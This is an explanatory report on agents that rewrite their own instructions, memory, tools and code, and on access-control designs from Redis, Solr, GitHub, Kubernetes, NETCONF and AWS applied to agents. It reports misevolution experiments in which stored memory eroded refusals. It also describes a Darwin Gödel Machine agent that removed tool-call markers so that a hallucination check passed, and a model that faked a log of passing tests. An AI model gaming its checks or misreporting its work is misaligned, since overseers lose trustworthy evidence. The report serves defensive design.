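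Organisations can now set a stricter limit when they install the gateway. They do this with a policy called `tools.gatewayPolicy`, which lists the exact tools that models may use and, for tools with several actions, the permitted ones. The policy rejects wildcards and groups, so a new tool stays unavailable until someone adds it by name. OpenClaw checks the policy just before a tool runs, and changing the policy requires a restart. People with administrative access can still change settings directly. The policy doesn't cover tools built into OpenAI's Codex when OpenClaw runs it, or other programs on the computer. If the policy permits a shell, the organisation still has to block the shell's access to the settings file.

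## Agents designed to rewrite their own instructions, memory and code

OpenClaw's developers gradually restricted what the agent could change about itself, although for a time they let it tune its own prompt. Other developers want their agents to learn from each task by rewriting their own instructions, memory, tools or program, and taking away write access would prevent that. Lin and colleagues call a system self-evolving if some measure of success guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. A memory that stores every conversation doesn't qualify, because no measure of success guides what it stores.

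### Four things an agent can rewrite

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may read orders and issue refunds of up to £50. Any of these changes could make it issue far more refunds while the limit stays at £50:

| What changes | Example | When it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A new line tells the agent to offer a refund before anything else | In every session that loads the file |
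| Stored memory | A note records that customers who got refunds left five-star ratings | When the software retrieves the note for a similar request |
| Tool library | The agent writes a refund tool that doesn't check for earlier refunds | Whenever the agent uses the tool |
| Program | A new version of the agent's code no longer rereads the order before paying | On every refund request |

As with a rewritten tool description, an operator who compared the permission settings before and after would see none of these changes.

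Instruction files and memory are text that the model reads, while tools and the program are code that the computer runs. The model may ignore a sentence in its memory, but the computer executes code as written every time. An agent that is allowed to run scripts can often run one it wrote itself without new permission. Memory is probably the hardest of the four to review. A person can read an instruction file in a few minutes, but a memory store can hold thousands of notes, and each affects the agent only when the software retrieves it.

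Some agents also retrain the model they run on. Lin and colleagues point out that an operator can exactly reverse a change to text but not a change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Safety lost through ordinary use

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiments on these changes in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested four routes: retraining the model, accumulating memory, creating or importing tools, and rearranging the workflow (the series of steps in which the program calls the model).

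The main memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past attempts. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and collected strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, taken from the safety test RedCode-Gen. Without the stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%, so the fall in refusals overstates the practical damage.

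The model's weights were identical in both tests, and the strategies came from ordinary programming problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it. Any long text about solving coding problems might also have weakened the refusals. A control with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded past actions and the ratings they had earned, and was followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned high ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the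 models did anything comparable without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure shows how strongly memory can steer a model, not how often a real agent would collect such memories.

A simulation of 100 customer conversations suggests how that could happen. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The test was small, but the logs show a plausible cause. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds please customers.

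#### Tools the agent made itself

Shao and colleagues tested self-made tools by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second involved using a similar tool where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that somebody might have built to write files outside the intended folder. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o.

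The paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76%", and Lin and colleagues repeat that figure for agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, but it is the worst model's score. Each model was tested on 25 tasks, and the best and worst were only five tasks apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score, also judged which actions were unsafe.

Unlike the memory results, these figures have no earlier measurement to compare against. They show that agents often write and reuse unsafe tools, but not that an agent with a tool library is less safe than one that writes new code each time. A library could make an agent safer, because fixing a stored tool once would fix it for every later use.

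In 34.5% of tasks, the tool was flawed. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Scanning each tool when the agent creates it would therefore address only about half the problem. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools and having a second model review each reuse, but they tested neither measure.

They also tested whether agents would adopt malicious tools written by others. They hid harmful code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package them as tools. GPT-4o refused one of the 371. Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.28%, and its refusal rate rose to 69.0% when it was instructed to assess the project's safety first.

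#### A better workflow that refused less

In the workflow experiment, an optimiser called AFlow revised an agent's program over 20 rounds to raise its score on short programming exercises. The resulting change looks harmless, as the best version generates three separate answers with the model and then selects one. But its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes the most dangerous.

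Simple warnings reduced these effects but did not remove them. For memory, the researchers told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety to the choosing step.

| Route | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from coding tasks | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
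| Memory from coding tasks | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past ratings | Actions against the user's or business's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Every model retrained on data it had generated also became less safe, even when that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

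Only the test with imported tools involved planted code. In the others, the agent changed without an attacker's help, though some of the harm still depended on a hostile person who then requested the harmful code or sent the dangerous archive. The refund and medical cases didn't need anyone hostile, so an operator who defends only against prompt injection would miss them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

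A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with test scores. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

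1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
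5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step matters because some of the best agents descended from mediocre ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a multi-language coding test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models never changed, so these 2025 results show how much the surrounding code can matter, even though newer models have long overtaken the ones used.

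The agents' edits were mostly sensible engineering. One gave the agent a tool that changed a single passage in place of one that overwrote whole files, and others made the agent try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. None of these edits required a new permission. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. When the researchers had the original agent make all the edits instead, progress slowed early, so the agents seem to have become better at improving themselves.

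#### The check that lost its markers

A persistent fault was that the agents' model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result during long sessions instead of using the tool. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that a model faked a log of passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the model's input, so the agent later treated its change as tested.

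Zhang and colleagues then used the same evolutionary process to remove this fault. They added markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three coding tasks.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by improving its logs and deleting imaginary tool calls. Another reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent. It had replaced the code that wrote the markers with a different log format, so the check had no markers to detect even though the problem remained unsolved.

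The researchers had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. But the check relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Let E be everything the agent can edit, V the evaluator's code and L the code that produces the records the evaluator reads. A trustworthy score requires

E ∩ (V ∪ L) = ∅.

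Hiding the evaluator's code protected it, but the agent could still edit the code that logged its tool calls. The software that runs the agent's commands could have recorded each call itself, outside the agent's code. Any system that scores an agent from the agent's own account of its work has the same weakness.

The edit may not have been deliberate deception. Its comments describe a move to a "structured format", which a programmer might write when tidying a log. Selection would favour the edit either way, because it raised the score. An operator therefore can't rely on finding signs of bad intent, and needs to check how an edit changes the evidence.

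Sakana AI says the researchers caught the problem because the archive preserved every change. It says markers were removed "in some cases" but gives no rate. The developers had asked for self-modification but had expressly forbidden this change, so it was only partly unprompted. The evidence here does not cover the 2026 system cards, in which Anthropic and OpenAI report on tests of their own models, so it doesn't show whether or how often those models changed their own permissions or instructions unprompted.

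### Does anything stay fixed?

In an ordinary agent, the model's weights and the set of tools stay the same between releases, so defenders can rely on them. Lin and colleagues claim that a self-evolving agent has "no immutable anchor", because the code that checks the agent can change along with everything else. Even without an attacker, such an agent can lose its safety checks. If a safety filter slows the agent down or rejects some high-scoring answers, versions without the filter will score better, and the selection process will keep them.

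The argument is right about checks inside the code that the agent may rewrite, but it is too broad as a claim about self-evolving agents in general. Lin and colleagues' definition allows designers to set fixed guardrails and limits on the search, and they concede that the designer keeps control of the outer loop in systems such as AFlow. They place the Darwin Gödel Machine among the systems where the problem is worst, but its agents could not change the archive or the rules for choosing parents.

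The claim fits Gödel Agent and Hyperagents better. In those systems, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the procedure for making changes is itself editable. But even an agent that can rewrite all of its own code runs on a computer whose operating system and sandbox it may be unable to change. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling on permissions relies on the same separation. A sandbox can't stop an agent from combining permitted tools in harmful ways, as Lin and colleagues would answer, but it can still set limits that the agent can't change.

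#### Signed instruction files

An operator could sign an instruction file with a private key stored on another machine. The agent's software would check the signature every time before loading the file, and reject the file if it had changed. The agent could still propose a better instruction, but it would have no effect until the operator signed the new version.

The program that loads the file must be outside the agent's control, or the agent could remove the check. Signing also suits only text that changes rarely, such as a short list of permanent rules, because having to sign every new memory would lead to approval fatigue. The agent would remain free to edit the rest. Shao and colleagues similarly recommend in their deployment checklist that any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety constraints go to a person.

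An agent's behaviour can change even when a signed file fixes its instructions. In the memory experiments, stored experience changed what the agents did while their original instructions stayed the same.

#### Versioned memory

Shao and colleagues also recommend recording every self-modification in a log that nobody can alter, marking versions that have passed safety tests and practising how to restore them. If the refund agent had used such a system, the operator could have restored the memory from round 50. The agent would have lost whatever else it learned in the next ten rounds, and the shop would not have recovered refunds already paid.

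The operator also needs to choose the right version for comparison. Lin and colleagues warn that each generation may weaken a safeguard too little for anyone to notice. Suppose an agent starts by refusing 98% of harmful requests and loses two percentage points with every update, and an alarm sounds if refusals fall by more than three points:

| Update | Refusals | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the approved version |
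|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 94% | 2 points | 4 points, alarm |
| 10 | 78% | 2 points | 20 points, alarm |

If an operator compared each version only with the one before it, the alarm would never go off. Comparing each version with the one a person approved reveals the decline at the second update. This works only if the approved version and the test requests stay the same.

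#### An external evaluator

The evaluator's location matters, as the marker case shows, but so does what it measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs selected agents for coding ability, so an agent that solved more problems while refusing fewer harmful requests would have counted as an improvement. Shao and colleagues therefore advise running safety tests on every change before it takes effect.

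Evaluators may also need to improve as agents get better. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluator evolve together. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase, and a new one can replace it only by doing better on trusted examples with known answers. The software then discards the old evaluator's scores. The design relies on the trusted examples staying fixed, so they need protection from outsiders as well as from the agent. A tampered benchmark could teach an agent to write insecure code, a risk that *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) explores with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

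An evaluator is of little use if changes can bypass it. Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent built around self-evolution, with 40 attacks on its self-update process. Hermes's security scanner blocked only one of them.

The timing of safety checks is also difficult. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent before using it as a parent, which gives people a natural point to intervene. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the later systems covered by *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task. A safety test completed before the task began would not cover a tool the agent wrote halfway through, so the software would have to check each new tool before its first use.

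Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and selection rules fixed to save computing power, not for safety, and they suggest that later versions could let the agent edit those rules too. They also suggest adding a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system and that the agent can't modify. A later version could include both, as long as the agent can't edit the rules for halting it.

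## Redis, Solr and GitHub: earlier failures, and the access rules that followed

Developers of server software had to prevent clients from changing certain settings long before AI agents existed. Redis, Apache Solr and GitHub each failed to do this, in ways that closely resemble the flaws in OpenClaw and the coding agents. Kubernetes, the network protocol NETCONF and Amazon's cloud service have stricter rules about who may change what. Much of this applies to agents too, but prompt injection breaks an assumption they all share.

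### Redis: a command that redirected the server's files

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory and saves copies to disk. Its `CONFIG` command changes settings while the server is running, including the folder and file name for the saved copy. A client with access to this command can therefore make Redis write files in unexpected places. According to Redis's security documentation, such a client may then be able to run code under the server's account.

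The developers designed Redis for trusted clients on a private network. Its creator, who blogs as antirez, wrote in late 2015 that 99.99% of its uses fitted that description and that the rest did not justify making Redis more complex. But many operators had mistakenly left servers open to the internet without a password. In a five-minute experiment, antirez broke into his own laptop through an unprotected Redis server. After he published the method, attackers used it against several servers, and he altered the steps to make them harder to copy.

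He doubted that stricter defaults would help much. The example settings file already had a line that limited Redis to connections from its own machine, but he expected users who couldn't connect from elsewhere to delete it and restart Redis.

Redis nevertheless added three protections over the following years. Since version 3.2.0, a server with default network settings and no password has run in protected mode, where it answers only clients on the same machine. Other clients get an error message that explains how to configure the server properly.

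Redis 6 introduced access control lists, which antirez had proposed in 2015. An operator can create a named user for each application and leave `CONFIG` out of that user's permissions. Before Redis 6, operators could only disable the command for everyone or rename it to something unguessable, a method that Redis now discourages.

The third protection applies to particular settings. As YaacovHazan explains in *Protected configs and sensitive commands*, Redis now refuses by default to change the folder or the file name while it is running. An operator can lift the restriction for all clients or only for local ones, but has to edit the settings file to do so, which means a client can't lift it with `CONFIG`.

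The three protections check different things: where a client is, who it is and which setting it wants to change.

| Who sends the command | Protected mode | Access control list | Protected settings, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, to an open server with no password | Refused | Refused only if the operator has restricted the default user | Refused |
| A hijacked application or agent on the same machine | Allowed | Refused if it has its own restricted user | Refused |
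| A thief with an administrator's password | Does not apply | Allowed | Refused |

An agent usually runs on the same machine as the software it manages, so lifting a restriction for local clients would lift it for the agent as well.

Protecting particular settings secures them better than the other two measures do, but this protection began as a denylist with only two entries. Attackers still find servers without these protections. Datadog Security Labs' *RedisRaider weaponizing misconfigured Redis* describes a later malware campaign that tried to use the same command. The attempt presumably succeeds only on older versions or where an operator has lifted the restriction.

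### Solr: a client could turn on what was off by default

Apache Solr, a search server, can format results with Velocity templates, and a malicious template can run code on the server. Solr therefore ignored templates sent with a request unless someone had turned that feature on. But a client with access to Solr's configuration API could turn it on by defining a new response writer, the component that formats results (Apache Software Foundation, *CVE-2019-17558*, 2019). The flaw affected versions 5.0.0 to 8.3.1.

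In the earlier notation, running a supplied template was outside A(P₀) but inside T(P₀). An operator who checked the settings would have found the feature off, but clients could still turn it on and use it. Copilot's automatic approval was likewise off until the agent changed a setting.

OSV's *CVE-2019-17558* (2019) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5, which assumes that the attacker already has some privileges. On a server without a login, anyone who can connect to the API has those privileges. GCVE's *CVE-2019-17558* (2019) notes that the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2019-17558* classifies it as "Information Disclosure", which is a poor label because the flaw lets an attacker run code.

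Solr 8.4 removed the feature, so there is no longer a setting to guard. This is safer than Redis's solution, but operators with legitimate uses for the feature lost it. Solr can still use templates stored with a search index's settings if an authenticated user uploaded those settings. To apply this rule, Solr must record who uploaded them, and Claude Code kept no such record for its permission rules.

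### GitHub: a field that users weren't meant to set

In March 2012, GitHub's website had a form for updating public keys, which identify users when they upload code. Each stored key had a field for the account it belonged to. The form was not meant to change that field, but the server accepted a new value if someone added one to the request. A user could therefore attach a key to another person's account and upload code as that person.

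GitHub had built its site with the Rails framework. *How Homakov hacked GitHub* explains that a standard Rails function, `update_attributes`, saved every field it received. It gives the example of a user who edits their own profile, adds a "role" field to the request and becomes an administrator. Developers call this fault mass assignment.

GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) recounts that the user homakov had opened an issue about mass assignment on the Rails project three days before the attack. The next day he privately reported a vulnerability to GitHub, which fixed it. He then found the flaw in the key form and used it to add his own key to the Rails organisation on GitHub, without reporting it first.

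GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012) dates the attack to 8:49 a.m. Pacific time on 4 March and the fix to 9:53. Homakov had compromised three accounts and uploaded a file to the Rails project as a demonstration. GitHub suspended him but soon concluded that he had meant no harm. The flaw also affected GitHub Enterprise, the version that companies run themselves. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2012-2055* gives the flaw a score of 7.5.

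#### From protected fields to permitted ones

Rails already had two optional defences. Developers could use `attr_protected` to list the fields that a request could not set, or `attr_accessible` to list the fields that it could. If they used neither, Rails accepted every field. Because `attr_protected` was a denylist, it missed any sensitive field that developers forgot to add.

Rails 4, released in 2013, made it standard for the code that handles a request to list the fields it accepts, for example with `permit(:title, :key)`. Rails drops any others, and if the developer forgets the list, it raises an error instead of saving the data. On GitHub's form, such a list would have discarded the account field even if nobody had recognised it as dangerous. OpenClaw later made the same change, from a denylist to an allowlist, for its agent.

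Rails also moved the list from the type of record, such as a user, to the code that handles a particular request. An administrator's form can then permit the "role" field while the ordinary profile form leaves it out. But each form needs its own list, and a developer can still permit too much in one of them. OpenClaw had a similar problem when it checked each chat command separately.

In 2019, the security organisation OWASP listed mass assignment as a separate API risk from excessive data exposure, in which an API returns fields the client should not see. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) reports that OWASP combined the two in 2023 as broken object property level authorization and ranked the new entry third. According to *API 03:2023*, excessive data exposure typically occurs when a server sends whole records and relies on the client to hide some fields, and mass assignment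 typically occurs when a server stores whatever it receives.

Combining them makes sense because both occur when the server checks access to the record but not to its individual fields. It is also a reminder to check reads as well as writes. OpenClaw's first fix to `/config` stopped clients with write scope from changing settings, but not from reading them.

### Kubernetes: users can't grant permissions they lack

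Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines. It defines permissions in roles, which list permitted actions, such as reading a type of record. A role binding gives a role to a user. A user who can edit roles might therefore write a more powerful one and assign it to themselves.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes the rule against this. Let perms(*u*) be the permissions that user *u* has, and perms(*r*) those in role *r*. The server accepts a new or edited role from *u* only if

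perms(*r*) ⊆ perms(*u*),

or if an administrator has given *u* a special right called `escalate`. Giving someone an existing role requires either the same condition or a right called `bind`. The permissions must also cover the same area, so a user who can read records in one part of the system can't grant the right to read them everywhere. Both conditions are in addition to the ordinary permission to edit roles or bindings.

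In the documentation's example, `user-1` can't list Secrets (the records that hold passwords and keys) across the whole system, so the server refuses if `user-1` tries to create a role that includes this permission. An administrator can still let `user-1` hand out certain roles by granting `bind` for just those roles.

Applied to an agent, the rule would work as follows. Suppose a coding agent can read the project and run its tests, and may also write permission rules for itself and for helper agents:

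| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Let a helper read the project | Accepted, because the agent can already read it |
| Let itself run any command | Refused |
| Let a helper browse the web | Refused |
| Let itself run the tests in every project | Refused, because the agent can run them in only one |

This would have stopped Amp's agent from approving all commands for itself, provided that every change went through the check. An agent that starts with policy P can then reach only policies P′ for which A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so its real authority T(P) equals A(P).

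The rule protects less when several agents can grant permissions, because it keeps the group's combined permissions from growing but doesn't stop one member from gaining permissions that another holds. Suppose one agent can read private files and another can browse the web. If the second shares its web access with the first, it follows the rule because it grants only access it already has, but the first agent can now read a private file and send it out.

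Kubernetes has no deny rules, so a role can only add permissions. Most agents do have deny rules, which makes the comparison harder. In Claude Code, deleting a deny rule gave the agent access to a previously forbidden file without adding a line to the settings. A similar check for agents would have to compare what the agent could do before and after a change, not just examine the rules the change adds.

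Some permissions also lead indirectly to others. Kubernetes leaves Secrets out of its standard read-only role because they can contain credentials for more powerful accounts. Its security guidance warns of several such permissions and recommends regular reviews. For agents, the obvious example is an unrestricted shell. It lets an agent do nearly anything on the machine, so the check would approve nearly any change the agent requested. OpenClaw similarly infers Full Access for such agents and skips the approval prompt.

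### NETCONF: a rule for every setting

Network operators use a protocol called NETCONF to configure routers and other equipment. The equipment's settings form a tree, and a schema defines each setting and where it belongs. Bierman and Bjorklund (2018), in *Network Configuration Access Control Model*, set out rules for each point in that tree, which makes this the most complete example here of field-level access control. When a user tries to change a setting, the server goes through these steps:

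1. If an operator has turned the access rules off, or if the request comes from an emergency recovery session, the server allows the change.
2. Otherwise, the server finds the user's groups and checks their rules in order. The first rule that matches both the setting and the type of change decides the outcome.
3. If no rule matches and the schema marks the setting as closed, the server refuses.
4. If the setting isn't marked, the server applies a general default, which is to refuse unless an operator has changed it.

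Rules can permit creating, updating and deleting separately. In one of the standard's examples, a group may update a network connection named "dummy" but not create or delete it. The server applies the same checks whichever command the client uses, including commands that a manufacturer adds later. When a client submits a batch of edits, the server works out which settings would change and checks only those. This would let a client with limited rights send back a complete copy of the settings with one permitted change.

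The marks in the schema let developers identify sensitive settings when they create them. One mark blocks changes, and a stricter one also blocks reading. The access rules have the stricter mark, so an ordinary user needs explicit permission even to see them. Bierman and Bjorklund considered it "not good enough" for developers to describe sensitive settings only in the documentation. Administrators would have to read it and write their own rules, and a new setting would be exposed until they had finished.

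An agent's settings could use the same design. Suppose the developers have marked the approval and MCP settings as closed. The operator then lets the agent change its model and, to avoid writing many rules, sets the general default to "allow".

| What the agent tries to change | Matching rule | Mark in the schema | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model | Allow | None | Allowed |
| The colour theme | None | None | Allowed by the general default |
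| Approval prompts | None | Closed | Refused |
| MCP servers | None | Closed | Refused |
| Approval prompts, after the operator allows everything under "agent" | Allow | Closed | Allowed |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. The server considers the mark only if no rule matches, and a rule for one part of the tree also covers everything below it. A broad rule therefore opens settings that developers have marked as closed, including any they add later. YumaWorks' *Access Control*, the manual for a NETCONF server, likewise describes the marks as a change to the default that an explicit rule can override.

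With this design, OpenClaw's write-scope clients could not have used chat commands to bypass the check on `config.patch`, because every route would have led to the same check. The marks would also have helped with the settings missing from the agent's denylist, if the developers had remembered to add the marks. A mark on one branch of the tree covers everything below it, so a new option under a marked sandbox branch would not need its own mark. But an override for one agent might be on another branch and need its own mark.

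Bierman and Bjorklund acknowledge some gaps. If changing one setting automatically changes another, the user needs permission only for the first. In an agent, changing a harmless-looking "mode" setting could turn off several protections this way. Two settings may also control the same thing. The rules don't cover local files, so they would not have stopped Copilot or Kiro from editing a settings file directly.

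### AWS: a limit on what a delegate can grant

AWS lets an administrator delegate the job of creating accounts and permissions. The danger, as AWS's *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries* explains, is that a developer with this power could attach an administrator policy and gain full access. A permissions boundary sets the most that an account can do. If I(*u*) is what a user's own policies allow and B(*u*) is the boundary, the user normally gets

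I(*u*) ∩ B(*u*).

A permissions boundary grants nothing by itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual machines. If her only policy lets her create users, she can do nothing, because the policy and the boundary allow none of the same actions.

In the longer example, an administrator named María wants a colleague to create accounts for new staff. She writes one boundary for the staff and another for the colleague. The colleague's boundary lets him create an account only if he attaches the staff boundary to it. He can't edit either boundary or remove one from an account. When he forgets to attach the staff boundary, AWS refuses to create the account, but he attaches it on his next try and succeeds. The new employee, Nikhil, has a policy that appears to give him full control over accounts, but the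 staff boundary still prevents him from creating one.

María's colleague has no access to the company's stored files, but he can create a user who does, which Kubernetes would not allow. AWS notes that María "effectively trusts" him with those files. He can also reset passwords and create access keys for other users, so his real authority includes everything the staff boundary allows.

It may include more than that, because in the example María exempts only her own account from her colleague's power to reset passwords and create keys. If the company had a second administrator, the colleague could create a key for that person's account and use it to get past both boundaries. The exemption is a denylist with only María's account on it, and she would have to add every other powerful account.

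A boundary also doesn't automatically block everything it leaves out. For example, a stored password can have its own policy that lets Nikhil read it, even though his boundary doesn't mention passwords. The boundary prevents this only if it explicitly denies access, as María's does for the company's logs.

AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* describes a common use, letting developers create roles for their applications. An agent that creates helpers is in a similar position. Suppose the operator's boundary limits every helper to editing the project, running its tests and reading two documentation sites. If injected text makes the agent create a helper with access to every command and website, the helper still gets only what the boundary allows. The agent can divide up the work as it likes, which is the flexibility Zhang and Zhang wanted from their fixed ceiling.

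The boundary has an advantage over the other two designs because AWS checks it each time the user acts. Kubernetes and NETCONF check a change when a client requests it, so an agent that edits the stored file directly avoids the check. A coding agent's software could check each action against a boundary stored outside the agent's reach, so that an edit to the project's settings couldn't grant permissions beyond it.

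The three designs would have worked differently against changes that agents or their clients could make:

| Change | Kubernetes' rule | NETCONF's rules | AWS's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot approves all commands by editing a project file | Does not apply to direct file edits | Does not apply to direct file edits | Approval stays on if the boundary requires it |
| An OpenClaw client with write scope adds a stranger to the allowlist | Stops it if the client has no right to edit the list | Stops it unless a rule allows it | Limits what the stranger can make the agent do |
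| OpenClaw's agent turns off its sandbox | Stops it, because the agent can't already run commands outside the sandbox | Stops it unless a rule allows it | Has no effect if the boundary requires the sandbox |
| An agent rewrites its own prompt | Does not stop it, because the agent gains no permissions | Stops it unless a rule allows it | Does not stop it |

Only NETCONF's rules cover the prompt, because they apply to every kind of setting, not just permissions. AWS's boundary is the only one that still works after a direct edit to a file. An agent could combine rules for each setting with a fixed limit on what it can do whatever its settings are.

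### When a request doesn't reflect the sender's wishes

All of these systems assume that a request expresses what its sender wants. A NETCONF server identifies the user when a session begins, then treats every request in that session as the user's own. This usually works when the user is a person. An agent also has one identity for the whole session, but the server receives the same username whether a request stems from the operator's instructions or from a web page the agent has just read.

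This makes exceptions for trusted users dangerous. An operator might reasonably give an experienced colleague the `escalate` right, but if an agent has it, anyone whose text the agent follows can use it. Solr's current rule for templates has the same weakness. If an agent can log in and upload settings, Solr will trust a template that an attacker persuaded the agent to upload.

Even Kubernetes' basic rule offers less protection when applied to agents. The rule makes sense partly because a person who shares a permission could have used it directly, so sharing it adds little risk. But if a prompt-injected agent gives its permissions to a helper that runs every night, the attacker's influence can last long after the original session ends.

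A Redis client states the length of each piece of data before sending it, so the server knows where the data ends and does not mistake its contents for a command. The Redis project therefore considers injection impossible under normal circumstances. A language model can't be protected this way because it receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream. Markers can label the parts, but the model may still follow an instruction in the text.

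An injected agent is a familiar threat in that administrators can be misled too, for example into clicking on a malicious link, and a good access system already limits what a stolen credential can do. But few administrators would hand over their access rights because of a comment in a source file, whereas GitHub's researcher could reliably mislead even the most resistant model he tested. The same text may also work on every installation that uses the same model.

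Fixed limits still work, because they don't depend on why the agent made a request. The operator should set them by considering what a stranger could do through the agent, not just what the agent needs. Permitted actions can still be unsafe. If a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to £50, no fixed limit can distinguish a refund the shop would want from one that a customer's message tricked the agent into paying. Where that difference matters, a person still has to approve the request, and the agent must not be able to give that approval itself.

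## Grok, Google Cloud and Cloudflare: live changes without enough review

Kubernetes, NETCONF and AWS all restrict who may change a setting, but these restrictions do little about a bad change from someone with access. In 2025, xAI, Google and Cloudflare each had a serious failure that began with a change to a live system, and none blamed an outside attacker. At Google and Cloudflare, the change came from routine work by people or programs. At xAI, someone with access to the system prompt got around the review.

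### Grok: a prompt that went live without review

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also answers questions in public posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one case, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

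In a statement that Gizmodo quotes, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had caused this. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It already had a code review process for prompt changes, but Neowin (2025) reports that whoever made this one bypassed it. The live system evidently accepted unreviewed prompts, so the process depended on employees choosing to submit their changes for review.

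xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, in the statement that IT-Online reproduces, it invited the public to comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further promises: extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

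xAI kept the first promise, at least initially, since The Decoder (2025) found the prompts on GitHub soon afterwards. Outsiders can't easily check the other two. Even the published prompts only help if they match what the live bot receives, and readers have to take xAI's word for that.

This was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change then too. A worse incident followed in July, when Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI traced the posts to an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been live for about 16 hours. Publishing the prompt gives little protection against this kind of change, because other code can also change the model's input.

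### Google Cloud: blank fields in every region

On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services began rejecting requests around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs Service Control with its own database, but Google copies policy data between the databases almost instantly.

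Google had added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May, releasing it one region at a time. The release caused no problems at first because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did for two weeks. Then a policy with blank fields was inserted, which Google called an automated quota update in its first account. The data reached every region within seconds, and Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted wherever it read the blank fields.

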